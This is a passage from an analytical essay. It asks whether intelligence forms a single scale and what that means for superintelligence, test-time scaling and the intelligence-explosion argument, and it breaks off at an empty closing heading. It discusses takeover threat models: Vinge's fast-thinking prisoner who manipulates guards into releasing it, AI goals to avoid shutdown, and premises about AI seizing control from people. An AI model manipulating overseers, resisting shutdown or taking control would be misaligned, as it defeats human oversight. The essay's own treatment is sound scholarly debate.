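Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with surprising failures. For example, an image-recognition program may be excellent overall and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A single scale makes a mistake that no human would make look like proof that the program is far below us, even though nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence. Like Pinker, they reject IQ scores as a measure of machines.

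This is a strong argument against giving every mind an exact score, but a weaker one against a rough ranking, because arbitrary weights matter less when one mind is better at more kinds of task. Suppose we divide mental work into 100 kinds of task, and a machine beats people by 0.3 points in 99 of them but loses by 0.5 points in manual dexterity. People score higher overall only if dexterity gets more than 37.5% of the total weight, and anyone who chose such a large weight would have to justify it.

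Chilson and Schwitzgebel convincingly reply that the list of tasks is arbitrary too. Someone could divide dexterity into 100 kinds, such as tying laces, peeling fruit and threading needles. If the machine loses each of these by 0.5 points, it wins 99 kinds of task and loses 100, and with equal weights people come out ahead. Counting tasks is therefore not enough to show that a mind wins "nearly everywhere". The ranking is secure only if the exceptions look minor under every reasonable way of dividing the work into tasks.

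Some comparisons pass this test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That ranking stays the same when the weights change, but it ranks minds by breadth rather than skill.

They also predict that AI will not surpass people at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. The models of late 2026 are still worse than people at some tasks, but uneven abilities don't guarantee that this will last. Imagine that people score 50 on each of three tasks and a machine scores 30, 60 and 90. If a later machine scores 60, 90 and 120, its abilities are just as uneven, but it beats people at all three. Whether engineers can raise the lowest scores depends on the technology, not on how many dimensions intelligence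 has.

Other critics of the single-scale view reject all comparisons between different kinds of mind. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them pluralists, and calls defenders of a single universal capacity realists. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked. This works on bare sand but would fail in a forest, where an animal needs landmarks. Realists say that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem, finding a path. Pluralists answer that ants and people face different problems, and that human observers impose the description "finding a path" on both.

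Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with the pluralist answer. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem because they allow that intelligence can be more or less general.

### No free lunch

Some critics believe that general intelligence is ruled out by the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem states that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than any other.

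For example, suppose you see two coin tosses and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses. If you always predict that the third toss will match the second, you are right for HHH, HTT, THH and TTT, which is four out of eight. If you always predict the opposite, you are right for the other four. Any rule is right for exactly four, because each pair of opening tosses is followed by heads in one sequence and by tails in another.

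François Chollet, the AI researcher who later devised the ARC puzzles, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we can understand a problem-solving method only in relation to a specific problem. He held that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

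Aaronson was annoyed by this use of what he called a trivial statement about random problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, gave a longer answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem treats all possible worlds as equally likely, and in most of them the past doesn't help predict the future. Someone who believed all possible worlds were equally likely would still give tails a 50% chance after seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row. Unlike most possible worlds, ours has stable regularities, and a mind that can find them has an advantage in a very wide range of situations.

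Yudkowsky used four ways of predicting coin tosses to show that some methods are more general than others:

1. A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others.
2. Laplace's rule learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 73 heads and 27 tails, that is 74/102, or about 73%. It would adapt just as well to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
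3. A person can also recognise patterns. If the tosses go HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time, while a person soon predicts each toss correctly.
4. Solomonoff induction considers every pattern that a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight. No real computer could run it, but it is more general than a person.

Laplace's rule ranks above the fixed rule but does not beat it on every coin. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is slightly better, especially at the start. But Laplace's rule loses very little there and gains a great deal on other coins, so only someone almost certain of meeting a 73% coin should prefer the fixed rule. The ranking therefore holds under nearly any realistic weights.

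Yudkowsky gave the same reply to the octopus example. People, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon even though they did not evolve there, because the physical laws they learned on Earth still apply. A person at a console could probably also learn to control a robot octopus, much as people learn to fly aeroplanes.

Legg and Hutter had already noted that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. This removes the mathematical objection, but any scale of general intelligence then has to favour some environments over others, and its defenders need to say which ones and why. Yudkowsky's appeal to the regularity of our world is a good reason to ignore patternless worlds, but it does not give us a way to compare two minds that are good at finding different kinds of regularity.

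### Are humans general?

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers had the same argument. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. He said humans "suck" at chess, for example, because they cannot remember and search enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

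Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

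LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, since real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports the point about the fraction. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort those sets into two groups, far more than anyone could learn. However, nearly all of these ways follow no pattern, so being unable to learn them is no more of a handicap in our world than being unable to predict fair coin tosses.

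Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines does not help to rank minds either. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, so by that standard it would be as general as a brain. His point about chess and aircraft is better evidence, because it is about what people have done with limited time and memory. People have learned far more skills than natural selection prepared them for, which makes them general compared with any other animal, even if they are specialised compared with all the minds that could exist.

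Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary programs easily beat him. They intend this to show how limited people are, but it also supports part of the single-scale view because, at least in chess, the ranking from worse to better continues far beyond the best human.

They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible", because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That is true, but a scale can be useful even if nothing can reach its limit. For example, the Kelvin scale is useful for measuring temperature even though no physical object can be cooled to absolute zero.

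Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for specialised systems, since a machine that divides its resources among many tasks has less for each. In their view, the same system should not both work out how proteins fold and do the laundry. They cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes far better than earlier methods did, and compare AI with living species, which usually become better suited to one habitat and less suited to others. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an earlier reply to Kelly's essay, argued that such trade-offs constrain evolved brains but need not limit machines.

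The strength of the trade-off depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several related tasks together can help with all of them, as it did for the early language models. They also accept that a large system can avoid the trade-off by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Such a system could, as a whole, beat people at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

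Their own goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Although they reject general intelligence, the first half of this definition describes a mind that would outperform people at all human tasks once it had learned them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. Speed has a unit and a true zero, but a system may learn some skills faster than others, so the ranking can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose one system needs 1 day to learn chess and 10 days to learn welding, and another needs 4 days for each. With equal weights, the second system learns faster, with an average of 4 days against 5.5. If chess gets 70% of the weight, the first system's average falls to 3.7 days and it becomes the faster learner.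 Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the measure to important tasks but leave others to decide which tasks are important.

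## Does a faster mind amount to a more intelligent one?

A system may learn chess quickly and welding slowly, so its learning speeds don't give it a single rank. But if engineers could run a mind a thousand times faster, it would do all its thinking in a thousandth of the time, and nobody would need to weigh one skill against another. Speed of thought has a unit, such as steps per second, and a true zero. Minds of the same design can be ranked by speed, the gaps between them can be measured, the ranking extends past the human range, and faster hardware speeds up every mental task at once. Speed therefore has all four properties people attribute to intelligence when they say it scales, though that supports their view only if a faster mind is a more intelligent one.

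### Einstein, a thousand times faster

In the June 2022 exchange, Aaronson used speed to avoid defining superintelligence. He imagined an AI that would say whatever Einstein would have said in the same situation, but a thousand times faster. Aaronson assumed that thinking is a form of computation, in which case a computer could do this by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Given the physics of 1904, the AI would discover special relativity in a few hours. General relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, would take the AI less than four more days. In one year it would do a thousand years of thinking without growing old.

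Aaronson then added AI versions of von Neumann, the mathematician Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, each able to work with thousands of fast copies of themselves and the others. He expected them to become the main intellectual force on Earth, leaving people with little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out. If such minds are possible, so is superintelligence. The argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence because it assumes only an increase in speed.

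Pinker objected that speeding up a brilliant mind would not make it brilliant at everything. He said that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and had in mind quantum physics and politics. In politics, Einstein thought only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Pinker also recalled that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to a world government. If Russell had thought faster, he would have given the same advice sooner.

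This is a good objection to calling a fast Einstein superintelligent in Bostrom's broad sense. It is weaker against the whole group, whose members have different strengths. Mateus Araújo, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, also thought Pinker was asking for too much, since discovering relativity in a few hours would be enough. He reckoned that the theories special relativity built on were in place by 1862, so a fast Einstein could have found it 43 years earlier. That may be optimistic, because Einstein's 1905 paper mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light, and the most famous of those was in 1887.

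### Too many theories to try

Pinker also objected that a thousandfold increase in speed would make almost no difference to a search through possible scientific theories, because the number of such theories grows exponentially with their complexity.

Suppose a theory consists of answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, so that each extra question doubles the number of possible theories. A mind that tests a million theories per second can try every combination of answers to 40 questions in about 13 days. A mind a thousand times faster can handle only 10 more questions in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With 100 questions, the faster mind would need about 40 trillion years. An insight that settled 50 of those questions in advance would help far more than the extra speed, because even the slower mind could then finish in about 36 years.

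Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein did not try theories at random, and a simulation of him would have the same skill at finding shortcuts. Aaronson had started with that skill and then added speed, so that he would not have to assume an ability that might be impossible. He granted that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than in one lifetime, but thought this a radical view that needed an argument.

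In 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years*, a theoretical physicist considers Einstein's career. Einstein lived for 76 years and spent decades of them on a unified theory of physics, apparently without any useful progress. The physicist attributes this to Einstein's background and interests rather than his age. They suited him to certain problems, but after he had solved those, the same interests led him to a theory that was never going to work. More years of work might have led only to more failure.

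The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. If this scientist thought a thousand times faster, the result would probably be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis agreed that a faster Einstein could have finished his great papers of 1905 within a day, but he did not think anyone could be confident about how much more Einstein would have produced.

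The physicist still thinks Aaronson's conclusion holds. A century of work by Einstein alone would not have produced the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, but a century of work by many physicists did. So an AI could simulate a population of scientists in which new geniuses keep appearing, which would solve the problem of a single mind running out of ideas. However, the physicists who developed the Standard Model also had particle accelerators, and a simulated population would have to wait for those.

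### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's remaining objection was that scientists learn from accelerators, space probes, laboratories and clinical trials, which don't produce data any faster when the scientists think faster. Aaronson had allowed for this by letting his AI Einstein propose experiments to human physicists. A one-week experiment would feel to the AI like a 19-year wait.

Computer designers have a formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law. Suppose 10% of a research project's time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up and 90% to thinking. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or 0.1009, of its original time, which makes it about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster.

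| Share of time that cannot shrink | Overall gain from thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

The share isn't fixed, though, because scientists with more time to think may choose their experiments better. If they needed only half as many experiments in this example, the overall gain would rise from 9.91 to about 20. Doubling their speed of thought instead would raise it only to 9.96.

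Mathematics needs almost no experiments, so it should benefit most from faster thinking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that his field, the theory of computation, had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, though the 24 hours refer to the release and not to the time the AI spent on the problems. But the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so something other than the need for experiments still limits progress, even in mathematics.

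### A dog with a thousand years to think

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) separated speed from intelligence by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever arrive at a human insight. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something that involves more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say what that would be.

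Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, and expected that after years of its own time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led the guards to set it free. Speed can be a great advantage in a contest even if it brings no new kind of understanding.

The dog example shows that extra time helps only with problems that a mind can make progress on. A person who needs an hour for a crossword would finish it in 3.6 seconds at a thousand times the speed, but a dog would still be unable to solve it. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. The rewiring would then raise the dog's intelligence, and the speed would multiply the benefit.

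Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of his 2014 book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and is best at work that can be divided among them.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, as people can do work that other animals cannot.

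The guide compares faster thinking, more thinkers and better thinking to a baker who bakes cakes faster, bakes more of them or bakes better ones. It also notes that the three scale differently. Someone thinking at ten times the normal speed could find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of the search by ten.

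Large groups of researchers may also get diminishing returns. A commenter on the guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot read most of what others write. A physicist who had worked on graphene thought that the remaining problems had become harder. His first experiment on the material was easy, but each later one was much more complicated. If he is right, fast minds would run into the same difficulty sooner.

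Bostrom accepted that the three forms are good at different tasks, but argued that any of them could eventually create the others. Fast or numerous researchers might, for example, work out how to build a better kind of mind. If so, all three could in the end solve the same problems. But speed can lead to quality only in minds that are already good enough to improve on their own methods. A dog's mind would never design anything, however much it was sped up.

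### What longer thinking buys AI models

Researchers can use today's AI models to test how far extra thinking can replace a better mind. Before answering, these models can write out a long chain of reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can let the same model write more tokens and see how much its answers improve.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at the UK's AI Security Institute with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Each model could submit many answers to a question and got credit if any was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above what testers usually allow.

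| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
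| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The limit is clearest on HealthBench, where using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved the score. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are less informative because their token budgets less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving even when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. Vinge's point about the dog applies here in a milder form, because the value of extra time depends on the mind that gets it. How much a model gains from longer thinking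 is therefore partly a measure of its quality.

Too much thinking can also make answers worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers prompted a model to keep thinking. Its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but fell steadily when they pushed it much further. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the turning point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. Newer models used millions of tokens productively, so the turning point depends heavily on the model and the task. One cause of the decline is that a model can find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues saw this most often on HealthBench, where scores dropped when they counted only a model's first or last answer.

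Thinking for longer helps little with questions that depend on knowing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini made up more false answers when it thought for longer. A person who has never learned the capital of a country cannot work it out by concentrating, and the same seems true of a model that can't look it up.

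Even when a problem requires only reasoning, its difficulty can grow faster than a model's ability to solve it. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave a family of open models arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with size, as one would expect if every step carries a small risk of error. A model that is 99% reliable per step, for example, would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but 500 steps less than 1%. Running such a model faster would not make it more reliable, whereas the ability to catch and correct its mistakes would let it complete many more steps.

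### Many attempts at once

Developers can also run many copies of a model on the same problem, which is closer to Bostrom's collective form. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success. More attempts won't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent. METR's repeated runs on the same task, for instance, usually all succeeded or all failed.

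Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told it whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they did not. Separate attempts worked best on that benchmark and HealthBench, where a model only has to answer a question, and less well on tasks such as software engineering, where each step builds on the last and a fresh attempt has to start from the beginning.

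Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, after about 2.7 years, a thousand attempts would cost about as much as one does now. Aaronson's multiplier is therefore financially realistic, although a thousand attempts are not the same as one mind thinking for a thousand times as long.

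### A better method

In October 2026 AI systems overturned a famous conjecture about the limits of speed. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each with at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. Checking every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more variables in the same time.

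Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the number may still grow exponentially. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for a puzzle with n variables, where c is a fixed number greater than zero. If c were 0.4, a thousandfold increase in speed would allow for about 25 more variables, whatever the puzzle's original size.

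An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains that the new method's running time is governed by this expression:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) replaces c and shrinks towards zero as n grows. For large enough puzzles, the new method therefore beats any method that needs 2^(cn) steps, even one running on a computer a trillion times faster. A faster computer could not have achieved this, because it leaves c unchanged.

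But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the formula's hidden constants, it equals 1 when n is 65,536, which means no saving over checking every assignment. When n is 2¹⁰⁰, far more variables than any computer could store, it is still 0.66. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time checks every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The method also does not help with every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

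For puzzles that fit in a computer, an older method called conflict-driven clause learning is a better example of what cleverness can do. When a program runs into a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it and never tries that combination again, which can rule out an enormous number of assignments at once. These programs routinely solve industrial puzzles with many thousands of variables, although they can still get stuck on much smaller ones. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat them in practice.

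The way AI found the refutation is also evidence about speed. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models independently discovered the core of a similar algorithm, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. That is roughly as much text as a hundred long books, so the model needed to think a great deal, but it cannot have succeeded by trying every possibility. Even if it had tested a new idea with each token, it could have covered every combination of answers to only 23 yes-or-no questions, and a model a thousand times faster could have covered 33 in the same time.

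## Does the argument for AI catastrophe need a single scale of intelligence?

An AI that finds better algorithms for logic puzzles might also find better algorithms for training AI. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described where this could lead. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that machines able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve them further. His argument takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

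1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, which can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. Machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good does not state the fourth step, but there is no explosion without it.

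Good's version of the argument doesn't contain the phrase "more intelligent". His ultraintelligent machine does better than people at every intellectual task, and that comparison doesn't require a single scale. "Better machines" has to mean machines that are better at designing machines, since a machine that was only better at chess would not design a better successor. Good concludes that human intelligence would be left behind. The machines would surpass people at everything only if their other abilities improved along with their ability to design, which Good assumes but does not defend.

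In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used "more intelligent" in every step of his argument. He argued that a machine more intelligent than people can create one more intelligent than itself, and so on until some machine is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers acknowledged that this wording assumes intelligence exists and can be compared across all kinds of system, and he then showed how to remove the assumption.

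Even if Good is right, a catastrophe also requires that the machines be able to take control from people and have goals that lead them to do so. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Both claims may be false, but showing that intelligence has many dimensions would not refute them, because a system could plan very well, drive badly and still have harmful goals.

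### Steroids in a box

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander made an intelligence explosion sound ordinary by comparing it to a small "strength explosion". In his example, someone puts steroids in a box with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens the box can take the steroids and become even stronger. People can understand this without believing in an essence of strength.

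Alexander thinks intelligence explosions have already happened in the same sense. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them teach one another and become more capable. Later they learned that adding iodine to the diet prevents a deficiency that lowers IQ. An AI that was better than people at designing chips could likewise provide the computing power for a better AI. Alexander claims only that the idea of an AI intelligence explosion makes sense, and leaves open whether one will happen.

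His box produces one gain, then the process stops. A longer explosion would take a row of boxes, each with a tighter lid. Suppose four lids require grips of 50, 60, 75 and 95 kg, and each dose adds 12 kg. Someone with a grip of 50 kg opens the first box and reaches 62, opens the second and reaches 74, and then cannot open the third. If each dose added 25 kg, the same person would open all four. The idea is equally coherent in both cases, but how far the process goes depends on the size of the gains and the tightness of the lids.

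The example also shows that the loop requires only grip strength, since that is what opens the boxes. Other kinds of strength, such as those used in running or punching, matter only if we want to know what the person could do after opening the last box.

### The betterness explosion

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought the argument depended on a vague word, "intelligence". In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve their health, wealth, looks and work habits. They also improve the theory, which makes them better at improving everything else. Soon they run a better business or raise a better army, and they can take over the world if they want to. It would then seem vital that the first person to discover the theory be very nice.

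The story is silly because we have no reason to expect a single theory to explain how to improve both jokes and armies. Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and improving them all is usually slow. He allowed an exception when something is holding many abilities back, since removing it can improve them all at once, as when a drugged person sobers up. This fits the evidence on stimulants, which help tired people most.

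Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that the comparison fails. One argued that a better cup of tea and a better car could not share a mechanism, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour might. Another pointed out that improving a mind doesn't require a general theory. If the mind ran on a computer, engineers could add neurons, see whether it got better at mazes, and keep the changes that worked. Hanson answered that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

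Language models have since weakened his case, because training larger networks on more data turned out to be a fairly general way to improve many mental abilities at once. But Hanson also disputed the narrower claim that one small team could leap ahead of the whole world. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation (2016), he compared intelligence to an economy with many industries, where a breakthrough by Google gives it an advantage in its own industry but not over every other firm. So far he has been right that no team would leap ahead. In autumn 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on Epoch AI's index.

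### Replacing intelligence with design ability

Chalmers's version of the argument replaces intelligence with two kinds of ability, which he calls G and H. G is any ability that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate, and Chalmers suggests programming. H is any ability that people care about for other reasons, such as doing science or waging war. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and each gain in G leads to at least as large a proportional gain in the next system, then G will explode. H will explode too if enough G always brings more H.

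Suppose each system is 10% better at design than the one that created it. After 49 generations, design ability (G) is more than 100 times its original level. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, it would take 73 generations instead of 49. A loose connection between the two abilities would therefore delay the explosion in H without preventing it.

The argument for catastrophe then runs as follows, with no mention of intelligence:

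1. People will build AI systems that are better than people at designing AI systems.
2. Each gain in design ability will lead to a comparable gain in the next system, for many generations.
3. Systems that are good enough at design will also have, or be able to create, dangerous abilities such as hacking and inventing weapons.
4. Those abilities will be enough to take control from people.
5. Some system that has them will use them in this way, and nobody will stop it in time.

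If intelligence is a single scale, a more intelligent system is by definition better at hacking and weapons research, so the claim about dangerous abilities seems to follow almost automatically. If intelligence is instead many abilities, that claim needs its own argument, and this is the main way that giving up the single scale weakens the case for catastrophe. Chalmers agrees that how closely mental abilities correlate in machines is an open question, and that correlations among people don't settle it.

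He offers two replies. First, the abilities need to rise together in only one type of system that people or machines could build, not in every possible mind. Second, a designer can build something that has an ability the designer lacks. The engineers who designed forklifts were no stronger than the people who drive them. Similarly, an AI that was hopeless at persuasion might train another that was very good at it.

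This second reply also addresses Pinker's objection about unity. He doubts that a single improvement would raise every ability, but skill at building AI could produce many abilities separately, just as skill at engineering produced both cranes and X-ray machines. Each ability may still need its own data and experiments. An AI could practise programming against automatic tests, but it would have trouble learning to negotiate treaties that way.

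The loop depends most on premise 2, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This premise raises the old problem of units. He admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale that ranks systems in the same order. For example, suppose four successive systems can finish tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Measured by task length, their ability doubles each time. If we instead score the same systems by subtracting 1 divided by task length from 1, they get 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and each gain is half the previous one. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the loop reaches systems that can do particular dangerous things, because the answer does not depend on how we score them.

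### Will the gains shrink?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attacks the proportionality thesis directly. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. Accepting a single scale of intelligence therefore doesn't commit a person to the intelligence explosion, which Chalmers can defend without such a scale.

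Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad attributes the decline to the problems getting harder, not to the researchers, so replacing people with AI would not remove it. He adds that the whole loop is limited by any step that can't be sped up, and that chip makers are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

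Chalmers defended proportionality by pointing to Turing. He argued that a modest difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

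Diminishing returns can cap the total gain from a loop of self-improvement. If one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. But progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because the researchers are improving too. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles its speed of work, whether progress accelerates depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

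| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, every doubling is harder than the last but takes less time, because the researchers speed up faster than the problems get harder. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last because difficulty grows faster than the researchers' speed.

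One of Thorstad's examples looks less discouraging in this light. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold. That is only about 14% more research each time, over some 21 doublings. If every doubling of computing power had made the researchers more than 14% faster, chip research would have sped up. But the researchers were human, so better chips helped them much less than they might help an AI that runs on chips.

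Thorstad would answer that abilities rise much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and predicting how proteins fold. But the chess and Go results depend on the scale, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad's other objection is stronger. He asks what it could mean to say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972 because their best chips have 33 million times as many transistors. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on how much faster a better AI would do AI research, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure.

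### AI research on AI in 2026

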